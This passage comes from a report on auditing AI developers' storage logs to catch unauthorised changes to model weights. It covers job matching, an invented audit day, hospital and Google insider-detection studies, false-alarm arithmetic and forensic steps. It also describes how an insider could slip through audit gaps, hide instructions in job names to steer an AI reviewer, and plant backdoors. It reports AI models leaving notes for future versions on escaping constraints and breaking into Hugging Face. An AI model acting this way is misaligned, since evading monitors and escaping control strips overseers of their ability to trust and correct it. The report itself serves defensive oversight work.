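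The rule can still accept too many writes from one job. If job 48213 saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and runs for two hours and nine minutes, it should write four checkpoints and a final file. A sixth file in the same folder could meet every condition of the rule. The auditor should compare the number of files with the number expected from the job's saving schedule, and look at any extra ones.

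### Checking routine explanations

Backup, replication and conversion programs also write model files, usually without a training job. Ignoring everything their accounts do would be as risky as filtering the serving machines' account out of the log, so each routine explanation needs a test of its own:

- **Restored backup:** the file's hash equals the registry's current hash for that location. An older version of M also has a known hash, but restoring it could remove a safety fix, so matching just any earlier hash isn't enough.
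- **Copy or replication:** the copy and the original have the same hash, and the destination is on a list of permitted locations.
- **Format conversion:** the auditor's own program repeats the conversion from the registered file and gets the same hash. If the conversion tool doesn't give identical output every time, someone has to compare the weights themselves.

The program looks for an approved job before it applies these tests, so a write that belongs to a job stays linked to it.

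### Choosing the time window

AW-310 allowed job 48213 to run at any time between 08:00 and 20:00. If the auditor used those hours for matching, a write to the job's folder at 19:30 would pass, even though the job finished at 13:41. It is better to use the job's actual running time, which was 129 minutes. Adding an hour for the upload gives a window of 189 minutes, or 13% of the day instead of 50%, so a write at a random time would be about a quarter as likely to pass. An insider doesn't choose times at random, so the window can't replace the checks on location and identity.

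The auditor should base the upload allowance on measured delays. They can take 1,000 past jobs, measure the time from the end of each job to its last completed upload, and choose the limit that 990 of them met. About one job in a hundred will then miss the window because of a slow network, and the upload program's log should show the delay. Allowing a whole day would avoid those cases, but on a cluster that runs a job in the same folder every day, almost any write to that folder would then match a job.

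The audit is worth running early the next morning, even if some log entries haven't arrived, because serving machines may load an altered file within hours. CloudTrail may keep trying to deliver a log file for 30 days, so the auditor should repeat the match after that. Both runs must include every job that was active on the audited day. A large training job may have started weeks earlier, and a program that loads only the jobs submitted that day would report all of that job's checkpoints as unexplained.

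### Matching in the other direction

Starting from the writes, the auditor can find changes that no approved job explains, but not work that should have produced a file and apparently didn't. A second pass starts from the jobs and the computing hours:

- An approved job used its 133 accelerator-hours but wrote no final weights. It may have crashed, which the scheduler's exit status should show. It may also have sent its output to a disk or bucket that no log covers.
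- Accelerators were busy when no job was running on them. Someone may have been testing the hardware, or training outside the scheduler.
- A job used 30 hours of an expected 133 and still delivered a finished model, so the auditor should check where the weights came from.
- The registry lists a file that the storage log has no write for. The log is then incomplete, or the file arrived by a route that nobody monitors.

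The last case means the second pass tests the logs as well as the staff. If a hundred approved jobs ended yesterday and the storage log records output from only sixty, the auditor should look for a logging fault before relying on any other result from that day.

### An invented day

This example is invented, and its proportions were not measured at any real developer. On Tuesday 15 September 2026, a developer's storage log contains 6,000 completed writes to protected locations. These are the folders that hold released weights, adapters, configuration files, system prompts and the checkpoints that staff fine-tune from.

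| Explanation | Writes explained | Writes left |
|---|---|---|
| Approved job | 5,940 | 60 |
| Routine service | 45 | 15 |
| Late paperwork | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong label | 4 | 2 |
| Clock error | 1 | 1 |

The program matches 5,940 writes, or 99%, to approved jobs. It then checks the other 60 against the routine explanations. Of these, 28 are replicated copies with the right hash, 12 are format conversions that the program can repeat, and five are restored backups. The remaining 15 go to the auditor, who spends most of the morning on them.

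Nine of the writes came from two jobs that started before anyone approved them. The writes meet every other condition. In each case the researcher had asked Brandt in a chat message, and Brandt signed the record that afternoon. The auditor asks Brandt, not the researchers, whether this is what happened, and checks that nobody has promoted the results. These nine writes should stay in a separate category, because if late approval counted as an ordinary match, an insider could alter a model first and find a plausible reason afterwards.

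Four more writes have the wrong job number because an engineer typed 48931 instead of 48913 in a settings file. The program looked up job 48931, which used different data and a different folder, so the writes failed the input and location checks. The auditor searches the scheduler's records for a job whose code version and input hashes match the writes, and finds 48913, whose record covers all four writes.

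The clock error affected the log entry for a checkpoint on a shared disk. The entry came from machine 22, whose clock had fallen 41 minutes behind since the last measurement, so the checkpoint appeared to have been written before its job began. The hourly test file that machine 22 writes to S3 shows the same 41-minute difference.

The last write, at 02:14 UTC, used an engineer's role to overwrite the 140-gigabyte file of released weights for model R, which has 70 billion parameters. The new file is exactly the same size as the old one, but its hash is different. The write has no job number, and no approved job had permission to write to that folder. The new file isn't a restored backup, because its hash doesn't match the one in the registry. Its header lists the same tensors in the same number format as before, which makes a conversion unlikely.

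A simple alarm for unusual activity might well have missed this write. Files of 140 gigabytes are common on such a cluster, engineers in other time zones work at 02:14 UTC, and the role had permission to write there. The write stands out because no approved work accounts for it. The auditor still doesn't know whether anyone altered R's behaviour, since a harmless edit to the header's free text would also change the hash. But R is in service, so the auditor should have reviewed this write first that morning, before the nine late approvals. A program can put such writes first by sorting the list by which condition failed and whether customers use the file.

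The 5,940 matched writes could still include the output of an approved job with a poisoned dataset, like Osei's.

### Why computing totals miss the change

An auditor might hope to find secret fine-tuning more simply, by adding up the cluster's computing hours and comparing them with the approved total. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token shows why this fails. Suppose someone fine-tuned R on 10 million tokens:

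6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes one accelerator 10,500 seconds, or about 2.9 hours. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators provides 24,000 accelerator-hours a day, so the fine-tune uses about 0.01% of the day's capacity. If the auditor's totals are accurate to within 1%, they could be off by up to 240 accelerator-hours, enough for 82 such fine-tunes. The gap between expected and permitted hours in AW-310 alone would be enough for nine.

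The job would also be short. A full training state for R takes up 980 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 16 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. They would finish the calculation in about 11 minutes, plus some time to load and save the weights.

Ten million tokens is a lot of text for this purpose. It amounts to 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, a third of the number Lamerton and Roger used to train their secret loyalty. They trained their simple backdoor with 896 examples, which at the same length would take one accelerator about eight minutes, though they didn't test a model as large as R.

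Proposals for governments to monitor computing power have the same limit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way for inspectors to check that nobody has broken agreed rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. For each snapshot they examined, inspectors would require a matching transcript and check that retraining from it would produce those weights.

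This also matches activity to declared work, and a snapshot without a transcript corresponds to an unexplained event. But Shavit's framework is meant to detect training runs that occupy many specialised chips for weeks or months. Shavit states that it doesn't apply to small-scale training, while acknowledging that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm. An 11-minute job could easily fall between two occasional snapshots.

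Minute-by-minute accelerator measurements are more useful here than daily totals. Suppose that on the invented day they show 16 accelerators near full load from 01:20 to 01:31 with no scheduled job. That load ended 43 minutes before someone overwrote R, so the auditor would look for reads of R's weights and of a dataset shortly before 01:20. If the measurements showed no unexplained load, the overwrite would be the main evidence.

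### Explaining access to hospital records

Hospitals provide the closest measured precedent for this kind of matching. They usually let many more staff open a patient's record than have a reason to, because refusing access could harm the patient, and they rely on the access log to detect misuse later. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) tested whether other data in a hospital's database could explain the entries in that log.

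The study used one week of access logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million entries for 12,000 users and 124,000 patients. The researchers also had records of about 51,000 appointments, 3,000 visits and 76,000 documents, and later added laboratory, medication and radiology records.

An *explanation template* in their system is a database query that must trace a path from a patient to the person who opened that patient's record. For example, if Dr Dave opened Alice's record, the query looks for an appointment between Alice and Dave. An appointment with another doctor doesn't explain Dave's access unless a further table connects the two doctors. The equivalent path in a model audit leads from the overwritten file to a job, from the job to its authorised-work record, and from that record to Osei, so the fact that some approved job was running that night isn't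 enough to explain the overwrite.

The share of accesses they could explain depended heavily on what they accepted as an explanation:

| What counts as an explanation | Accesses tested | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document linking patient and user, or an earlier access by that user | All | 90% |
| The same, plus links through groups of colleagues | All, on the seventh day | Over 94% |
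| Appointment, visit or document linking patient and user | First accesses only | About 11% |
| Shortest templates found automatically, with the added records | First accesses, seventh day | About 34% |
| Longer automatic templates that use groups | First accesses, seventh day | 73% |

The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the log consisted of repeat accesses. Once a user had opened a patient's record, the system could use that access to explain every later one. A staff member with no good reason to open a record would therefore have to explain only the first access. Developers shouldn't use this template for model files, since an engineer who overwrote R last month could cite that as the explanation for doing it again.

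Many first accesses had no direct explanation because hospitals book appointments with doctors, not with the nurses who work with them. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used the records that staff opened to infer who worked together. If *nᵢ* people opened patient *i*'s record, the connection between two users is the sum of 1/*nᵢ*² over all patients whose records both opened. A record that only two people opened adds 1/4 to their connection, while one that twenty people opened adds 1/400. A clustering program then divided the staff into groups, one of which clearly consisted of cancer centre staff. A patient's appointment with a doctor could then explain why a nurse in the same group had opened that patient's record.

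Wider groups explain more accesses but make the explanations less meaningful. When Fabbri and LeFevre put all staff in a single group, they explained 81% of first accesses on the seventh day merely because those patients had an appointment or some other event with somebody. To measure this problem, they mixed the real log with an equally large fake one that paired users and patients at random, then counted how many fake accesses the templates explained. With fairly broad groups, over 90% of the explained accesses were real. When they added the laboratory, medication and radiology records and kept the same groups, the real share fell to 66%.

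However, random pairs are an easy test. Only about 0.03% of possible user-patient pairs appeared in the real log, so a random pair seldom resembles normal work. Real misuse can resemble it closely, as when a nurse looks up a colleague's test results on her own ward or an engineer alters a model that their own team maintains. The study also had no list of accesses known to be improper, so the 94% measures how much of the log the templates can explain, not how much misuse they can find.

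Later hospital work gives mixed results. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012) added explanations based on which employees treat which diagnoses, so that compliance officers would have fewer accesses to review. The work led to a company, Maize Analytics. A promotional slide from a research showcase, Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), claims that the company's product filters out 95% to 99% of accesses.

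Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, reported much lower figures. They studied rules that flag high-risk accesses, such as opening a family member's or co-worker's record, using a week of data with 8 million accesses. Five simple reasons could explain between 16% and 43% of the flagged accesses. Fabbri co-wrote the paper, so the difference probably reflects the different question being studied more than a disagreement. Routine accesses are easier to explain than those a rule has already flagged as risky.

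Independent confirmation is scarce. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) lists limited context in logs and a lack of validated measures among the gaps in early research. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers rarely test their methods on real audit logs.

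### How model files differ from patient records

A developer should be able to explain a larger share of its log than a hospital can. Doctors can't stop to write a reason for every record they open, so Fabbri and LeFevre had to infer the reasons from appointments and other traces. Programs make most writes to model files, and a scheduler can attach a job number to each one automatically. If a developer can explain only 94% of its writes, the likely cause is poor record-keeping. That rate would have left 360 writes to examine on the invented day instead of 15.

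The hospital study is still a good guide to where unexplained events will come from. The departments with the most unexplained events included the nurses who insert intravenous lines throughout the hospital and the anaesthetists, who work with patients from many departments. At an AI developer, storage administrators and on-call engineers are in a similar position. They access many teams' files without a training job to explain it, and they have the permissions an insider would most want. A developer should require them to open a ticket for each task instead of adding a template that counts all their access as explained.

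Fabbri and LeFevre also found that large numbers of unexplained accesses can point to missing data. Many of the accesses they initially could not explain came from radiology, pathology and pharmacy, whose staff rarely have appointments with patients but do receive written requests. Adding those requests raised the share of first accesses that the shortest templates explained from 13% to 34%. An auditor who finds 200 unexplained writes from one conversion service should check whether that service keeps request records that nobody has connected to the audit.

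Discovering templates automatically is riskier for model files, because a common path may not be an authorised one. Fabbri and LeFevre's program proposed any path that explained at least 1% of the accesses it examined, and an administrator would then approve the sensible ones. If engineers on one team routinely overwrite checkpoints without approval, a program that learns from the log will propose that habit as an explanation.

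It also matters who creates the evidence. Someone other than the doctor often books a patient's appointment, usually before the doctor opens the record. But a researcher may write the request, choose the dataset and submit the job, so most of the explanation comes from the person being audited. One of the hospital templates had the same weakness, since it accepted a document the user had produced as the reason for their access. In a model audit, at least the approval has to come from someone other than the researcher.

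In a hospital, a good reason for opening a record usually makes the access acceptable, because the harm lies in someone seeing a record they had no need to see. A change to a model can be harmful even when there was a good reason for it. A hospital may also have hundreds of small violations and can reduce them over time, while a developer may have a single altered model in several years, so an audit that accounts for 99.98% of 6,000 writes but misses the overwrite of R has failed.

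Emergency access can undermine an audit at a hospital or an AI developer. Most hospital systems let staff authorise their own access in an emergency. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records this way. When so much access goes through the emergency route, an auditor can no longer learn anything from its use. A developer's on-call engineers should need their emergency credential so rarely that someone can review every use.

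Hospitals also have evidence about what to do with the events that remain. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a 2018 trial at a large academic medical centre, whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees for opening records without permission. The researchers randomly chose 219 to receive an email the same night, saying that the system had found no work-related purpose for the access and that unauthorised access violates privacy. According to HIPAA Journal, four of the 219 opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no email.

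Asking questions promptly would probably work as well on researchers who start jobs before getting approval. It is a bad idea for the 02:14 overwrite. If the engineer did it, an automatic email gives them a night to delete the evidence. If someone stole the engineer's credentials, the thief may be reading the engineer's email too.

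## Log volume and false alarms

The invented developer had 6,000 protected writes in a day, and its auditor could examine the 15 unexplained ones in a morning. A real developer's workload depends on how many jobs its clusters run, how often they fail and how many files they write. Little of this data is public, as Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes, and most of the available figures don't come from the leading AI developers.

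### Jobs, failures and checkpoints

Lablup, an infrastructure company, studied 504 accelerators that trained a language model with 102 billion parameters in late 2025. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) analysed a much larger public dataset from the cloud company Alibaba. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured a research cluster at Harvard University. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) described a Japanese cluster used only by one medical language-model project. Lablup also cites Meta's figures for training Llama 3.

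| Cluster | Accelerators | Recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 111,321, rising to 155,410 | 40.5 million job executions in 185 days, about 219,000 a day |
| Harvard | 2,000 | 7.1 million jobs in 26 days, about 273,000 a day |
| SAKURAONE | 800 | 16.9% of jobs failed |
| Lablup's study | 504 | 224 multi-machine sessions in 73 days; 523 checkpoints in 55 days |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days |

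The number of jobs depends more on how people divide their work than on the size of the cluster. Harvard's cluster is much smaller than Alibaba's but ran more jobs a day, many of them on ordinary processors. The run that Lablup studied had only about three sessions a day, but for most of the training it saved a checkpoint every 2 hours 13 minutes. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes, and the run wrote roughly 12 terabytes a day.

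A checkpoint can also consist of many files. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) explains that DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, writes each shard to its own file, producing hundreds of files for each training process. Lablup's run used 480 accelerators at a time. Lablup doesn't report its file layout, but as an illustration, if each accelerator had one process that wrote 200 files, every checkpoint would have 96,000 files and the run would make over 900,000 writes a day. Eleven such runs would make about ten million writes a day.

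Failures are routine at this scale. Meta's run had nearly eight interruptions a day, and Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure about every 30 minutes. The failed jobs on SAKURAONE used only 0.3% of the accelerator time, presumably because most failed early, but each failed job leaves a scheduler record and perhaps some incomplete files for the auditor to explain.

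Searching for approved jobs that produced no output would raise especially many false alarms. Zhang and Liao found that 52.7% of Alibaba's executions, about 115,000 a day, never became ready to run, even though the machines had enough accelerators for them. The auditor should therefore exclude jobs that never started before looking for missing weights.

Jobs that stop early are also common. Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of the accelerator time on SAKURAONE, because researchers set generous limits and cancelled training once the model stopped improving. A job that used 30 of its expected 133 accelerator-hours and still produced a model may therefore be normal.

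### Work by AI agents

AI agents add to log volume, but the leading developers have published few figures that an auditor could use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports two company claims from mid-2026. OpenAI said the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, and Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. Neither figure gives the number of agents, jobs or file accesses.

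In the Harvard measurements from 7 July to 1 August 2026, people who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of users but submitted 55.8% of jobs. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for humans. They cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for humans, and about a third of their jobs finished within a minute.

Agents ran file-reading and editing tools 433 times per 100 jobs submitted, compared with 15 times for humans. Zheng and colleagues attribute some of this to agents reading long files in small slices, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An auditor who logs every read on a shared disk would get a separate entry for many of these slices.

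The Harvard ratios show how agents can change a log, but they don't predict log volume at OpenAI or Anthropic. A university's users choose their own agents, and few of them work on valuable model weights. An AI developer probably has more agents and tighter controls.

### What breaks the match

When a failed job restarts under a new number, it loses its link to the original approval. The software in Lablup's study retried failed sessions automatically, making 73 attempts in 12 chains, typically 11 minutes apart. If job 48213 fails and the scheduler restarts it as job 48229, a record that names only 48213 won't cover the new job's writes. The scheduler should save the original job number with every retry. The auditor still has to check that the code, data and settings are the same.

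Because sharded checkpoints consist of many files, one wrong folder name in a job's record could produce 96,000 unexplained writes. It is better to match each checkpoint as a unit, using a list of its files and their hashes that the training system writes after the last shard. The auditor's program then reports one problem for the whole checkpoint, but it must still compare every file with the list, or an insider could replace a single shard. A crash during a save leaves shards without a list, and these shards should expire automatically unless someone needs them.

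Renamed paths can cause false alarms because many programs save files to a temporary folder and rename them once they are complete. If AW-310 permits only the final folder, the first write fails the location check. The auditor can follow the rename in the log or use the hash to connect the two paths. Teams also reorganise their folders, which can make every record for an old project point to the wrong place.

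A developer that uses several clouds has to join logs with different account names and request identifiers. When someone copies a model file from one cloud to another, the first cloud's log shows a read and the second's shows a write, and the two entries may match only in approximate time and size. Some storage services also calculate checksums that depend on how the program split the upload, so identical files can have different checksums. The developer should compute its own SHA-256 hash of each file and keep one table of identities for all its clouds.

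Identifiers may also be missing. In the Alibaba data, the job identifier was empty in 89.0% of the records that Zhang and Liao used. Alibaba may have removed identifiers before publishing the data, so its internal logs could be much more complete. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) used what appears to be the same dataset and tried to join 77.83 million executions to records of their delays, but only 47.1% matched. Coverage rose abruptly around day 108, and within a narrower window the study could match all but about 109 of 251.88 million accelerator-hours. An auditor with a poor match rate should plot it by day first, since a change in logging may explain most of the gap.

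Agents make the identities and timestamps in logs less reliable. Agents at Harvard used the same accounts as their owners, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer whether a person or an agent ran each command from the program that started it. They also saw agents reset the access and modification times of many files at once to stop the cluster from deleting old files in temporary storage. An auditor looking for recent changes would find thousands of files with new dates but unchanged contents.

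Finally, the approved work keeps changing. SAKURAONE ran large training jobs from mid-January 2025, then within weeks moved towards medium-sized jobs, probably for fine-tuning. In Lablup's run, the time between checkpoints rose from 2.23 hours to 3.32 and then fell to 1.36 as the training moved to longer texts. A detector that had learned the first schedule would have raised an alert at each change.

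*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that engineers continually add new code during pre-training runs that last months. A record that names one code version would soon be out of date, so the developer has to approve each update and note when it took effect. The paper also describes faults without a clear signal, such as a training run that departs unexpectedly from its normal course, and sabotage inside an approved run could look similar.

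### The arithmetic of rare changes

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real changes are rare. Suppose someone alters a model without permission twice a year, and the audit catches 90% of these changes. Then

share of alerts that are real = *dm* / (*dm* + *F*)

where *m* is the number of real changes a year, *d* is the share the audit catches, and *F* is the number of false alerts a year. Here *dm* is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that a detector flags. If a developer logs ten million events a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.01%, it will have 1,000 false alerts a day, or 365,000 a year.

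| What raises an alert | False alerts | False alerts a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that scores all ten million daily events | 1,000 a day | 365,000 | About one in 200,000 |
| Write that no approved work explains | 15 a day | 5,475 | About one in 3,000 |
| Promotion that no approved work explains | One every five days | 73 | About one in 40 |

All these inputs are illustrative. The real number of unauthorised changes is unknown, and the table assumes that each method catches the same 90% and that each change raises one alert. If there were only one unauthorised change every five years, the figure for promotions would be about one in 400 instead of one in 40.

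At ten minutes per alert, reviewing 1,000 alerts takes 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. Reviewing the 15 unexplained writes takes two and a half hours. There are only 73 unexplained promotions a year, so one person could spend a whole day on each.

Catching more of the real changes barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the detector in the top row caught all of them, about one alert in 180,000 would be real. For one alert in ten to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one in 225 million harmless events. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999, and concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

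### Google's Facade system

Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe a system that Google has used since 2018 to find employees who misuse their access to documents, database tables and internal websites. To show why it is needed, they give the example of a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce 10,000 alerts a day from ten million events, so many that analysts would soon ignore them.

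Facade describes an employee mainly by the colleagues they meet, review code with and share managers with, and describes a document or other resource by the people who have used it before. A neural network turns each description into a vector (a list of numbers), and Facade gives the event a high score if the two vectors point in very different directions.

Google has few examples of real attacks to train on, so the developers create artificial ones. They take an employee from one real event and pair them with the resource from another employee's event. The network learns to tell real pairs from these mismatched ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training ranks events by a quantity called *lift*:

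lift = *P*(*a* | *c*) / *P*(*a*)

The lift of an access *a* for an employee with context *c* is *P*(*a* | *c*) / *P*(*a*), where *P*(*a*) is the probability of that access among all events and *P*(*a* | *c*) is its probability for an employee with that context. Suppose one access in 10,000 at a company is to the design documents for M. For people who work with Osei, it is one in 100, so the lift is 100. For people in payroll, it is one in a million, so the lift is 0.01 and the anomaly score is high. Employees who normally need a rarely opened document can therefore open it without raising an alert.

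Facade takes two further steps to reduce alerts. It drops a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar, on the assumption that an attacker is unlikely to control them all. It also groups each person's actions over seven days by similarity and adds up the highest score from each group. Different kinds of suspicious access therefore raise the total, but hundreds of nearly identical web requests count roughly as one.

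To test the system, fifteen Google employees simulated insider attacks for two weeks. Each looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, on one of four subjects. One subject was AI research, where the targets included model weights. Investigators linked 980 logged events to these attacks, among about ten billion events a year.

The highest-ranked attack event was among the most suspicious 0.0003% of all events. At Google's volume, analysts would have to examine about 80 events a day to reach it. They would have to examine 0.01% of events, or about 2,700 a day, to find at least one event from three of the four subjects. Kantchelian and colleagues considered this too much work, so they ranked people instead of events. With ten people examined a day, out of more than 100,000 employees, the system found three or four of the fifteen attackers.

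That is impressive for so few examinations, but eleven or twelve attackers still went undetected. If a company had two real insiders a year and found them at the same rate, it would examine 3,650 people a year and find an insider about once every two years, or once in about 7,800 examinations.

Facade would also be a poor fit for model files without major changes. It doesn't distinguish between viewing a resource and altering it, and it gives low scores to people who work with a resource every day. If an engineer on R's own team had overwritten R at 02:14, Facade would probably have missed it. Kantchelian and colleagues say it doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers to describe them. Its rule about similar behaviour would be dangerous if applied to agents, since one person can launch a hundred of them to do the same harmful thing.

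### What invented insiders can't establish

The Facade test measured how well the system detects people who search outside their normal work, which is what it was built to do. None of the volunteers was asked to alter a model. All were interested in security, and most were software engineers. A real insider might work more slowly or stay within their own team's files.

Fifteen people is also a small sample. If four of fifteen independent attackers are caught, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 55%. The uncertainty is probably greater here because the volunteers could work together. A simulation can't show how many real insiders a company has, so *m* in the formula remains a guess.

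Many studies that use synthetic data rely on the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, which contains artificial records of employees' activity. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, its creators generated the harmless activity by random sampling, which makes it much more predictable than the behaviour of real staff. A detector can therefore have fewer false alarms on this dataset than it would in a company. Even so, studies often report false positive rates of about 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms from ten million harmless events.

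A synthetic log of model files could mislead in the same way. If its jobs never restart, its checkpoints are always complete and nobody mistypes a job number, nearly every harmless write will match authorised work. Developers should test a matching program on their own logs, including failed jobs, before they trust its false positive rate.

### Reducing the alerts

The easiest improvement is to apply rules before anomaly scores. A detector that scores every event has to process millions of reads and writes that approved jobs already account for. Matching events to approved jobs removes these, and the scores can then help the auditor decide which of the remaining 15 writes to examine first. Kantchelian and colleagues recommend using rules and anomaly detection together, because rules are precise about the behaviour they target but can't cover every new attack.

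Using the score to discard alerts is riskier. If it cut the list from 15 writes a day to five but also removed 30% of the real changes on it, the share of alerts that are real would roughly double, to one in 1,450. However, the audit would miss 0.74 real changes a year instead of 0.2. The list takes two and a half hours to read, and shortening it would not save enough time to justify the extra misses.

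Strict checks are probably more useful near promotion than elsewhere. If nobody can promote files from the experimental folders, the auditor can ignore most unexplained files there and spend the time on promotions. The checks also have to cover internal use. Transformer points out that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face included one that had never been available to the public.

Matching never flags changes hidden inside approved work, but random sampling can help find them. The auditor picks some of the day's 5,940 matched writes and examines the data, code and approval behind them. A sample of 20 a day has only a 0.34% chance of including one particular altered file, so sampling is more useful for finding common errors. If 300 random writes contain no wrong matches, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But 1% of the day's matched writes is still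 59, and a single altered model could easily be among them.

Sampling works better for promotions because there are fewer of them. Examining a random quarter of promotions gives a 25% chance of selecting an altered model each time one goes into service, but the examiner still has to recognise the change.

All these remedies work only if someone looks at the results. Banerjee, who co-wrote *AI Integrity*, worries that nobody reads the logs. This is plausible for a team that gets 1,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. Unread logs can still help investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards, but they won't stop anyone from promoting the altered model.

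AI models could read every alert, but they would be most useful on a list that matching has already shortened. Suppose, again using invented rates, that an AI reviewer dismisses 95% of false alerts and keeps 90% of real ones. It would reduce the 1,000 daily alerts to 50, and about one in 11,000 of the remaining alerts would be real. If it reviewed only the 15 unexplained writes, it would leave fewer than one a day, and about one in 170 of those would be real.

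Lamerton and Roger's experiment gives a rough idea of real error rates, although it tested training data instead of logs. Across the three samples, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its top rating to an estimated 43% of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on the unexplained writes, about one in 150 of its top ratings would identify a real change, and it would miss more than half of the real changes. Its precision was much higher in the experiment because poisoned conversations were far more common there.

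An insider can also try to influence an AI reviewer. Zheng and colleagues warn that instructions hidden in downloaded documents or setup scripts could take control of an agent that reads them. A job name or code comment could carry similar instructions to the reviewer. If the same model does both the work and the review, it could also leave messages for itself. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for its future versions, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

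Letting the reviewer propose explanations is therefore safer than letting it close alerts. For the four writes with the wrong job number, it could suggest that job 48913 produced them. An ordinary program would then compare the code version and input hashes with that job's record. If they didn't match, the writes would stay on the auditor's list, however convincing the explanation.

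## Establishing whether a flagged model was altered

At 02:14, someone used an engineer's role to overwrite R's released weights, and no approved work accounts for the write. The auditor has to find out what is in the new file without destroying evidence or leaving a suspect model in service.

### The order of work

The auditor should save the evidence first, run the quick tests before the slow ones, and leave the repair until last, because it overwrites evidence.

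| Step | Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve file versions and logs | Copies are safe | Later loss of evidence | Deletions before the alert |
| Suspend promotion | No new release can use R | Further spread through releases | Altered copies already in service |
| Compare hashes | Match | A change to this file since someone recorded the hash | An earlier change; a replaced reference; altered copies elsewhere |
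| Trace lineage | An approved job produced the file | An unapproved source, if the logs are sound | Poisoned data or code inside the job |
| Compare weights | Every number is identical | A change to the weights | A changed tokenizer, configuration or prompt |
| Test behaviour | No harmful difference | Obvious changes in the areas tested | Behaviour that needs an untested trigger |
| Restore or retrain | Every serving copy matches a trusted hash | Continued use of the altered file | Altered models descended from it |

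The auditor needs both versions of R. If the bucket keeps old versions, the auditor should switch off any rule that deletes them and copy both files, 280 gigabytes in all, to an account that the engineer's role can't reach. The logs need the same protection. If a serving machine has already loaded the new file, someone should copy its memory and local disk before it restarts.

The suspension should cover R, its adapters, and any fine-tune that read the file after 02:14. Whether to cancel the engineer's credentials is harder to decide, because doing so would alert an intruder. For a model in service, a second overwrite is probably the greater danger, so the auditor should cancel the credentials as soon as the logs are safe.

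Customers shouldn't have to use a suspect model while the tests run. Once the auditor has saved the evidence, engineers can switch the service to the previous version, provided its hash matches a trusted reference. The auditor can then examine the saved copy for as long as necessary.

### What a hash comparison settles

Once approvers sign the hash of a finished model, that hash stays correct until they approve another version. A model in training has no such reference, because each training step changes its weights to values that nobody knows in advance.

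The training system can still hash each checkpoint when saving it. Suppose job 48213 saves a checkpoint at 12:02, someone edits the file at 12:10, and the job crashes and restarts from it. The restart program can detect the edit by hashing the file before loading it and comparing the result with the 12:02 hash. But if malicious code altered the weights in memory at 12:01, the 12:02 hash was computed from the altered weights, and the check passes.

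For R, the auditor should take the reference from several places, such as the registry, the signed approval and the evaluators' records. An insider who replaced one reference might not have been able to replace the others, especially if one is in a ledger whose entries are linked by hashes. The auditor also has to hash the local copy on every serving machine. This takes 140 seconds per machine at one gigabyte a second, and all the machines can do it at once.

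To rule out a harmless edit to the header, the auditor hashes the header and the weights separately in both versions. If only the header hashes differ, the weights are identical. If the weight hashes differ, hashing each tensor separately shows which ones changed.

### Tracing the new file

The 02:14 write has no job number, but the auditor can search every bucket for another file with the same hash. If there is an identical file in an experimental folder, for example, its log entry may lead to a training job and its dataset, which somebody can read. If there is no other copy, and the machine that sent the upload made no large reads beforehand, the file probably came from outside and the auditor has to learn what they can from the weights.

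The auditor also has to look for models derived from the new R, because restoring R wouldn't repair them. Between 02:14 and the alert, another job may have fine-tuned the new R or used it to generate training data for a different model.

### Comparing the weights

The auditor next subtracts the old value of each weight from the new one. The pattern of differences can show how someone made the change:

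- If a handful of numbers differ, the likely causes are disk corruption or a direct edit.
- If almost every number differs by no more than a rounding error, someone may have converted the file to another format and back.
- If many tensors differ by more than rounding, someone probably fine-tuned the whole model or substituted a related one.
- If only certain matrices differ, someone may have merged an adapter.

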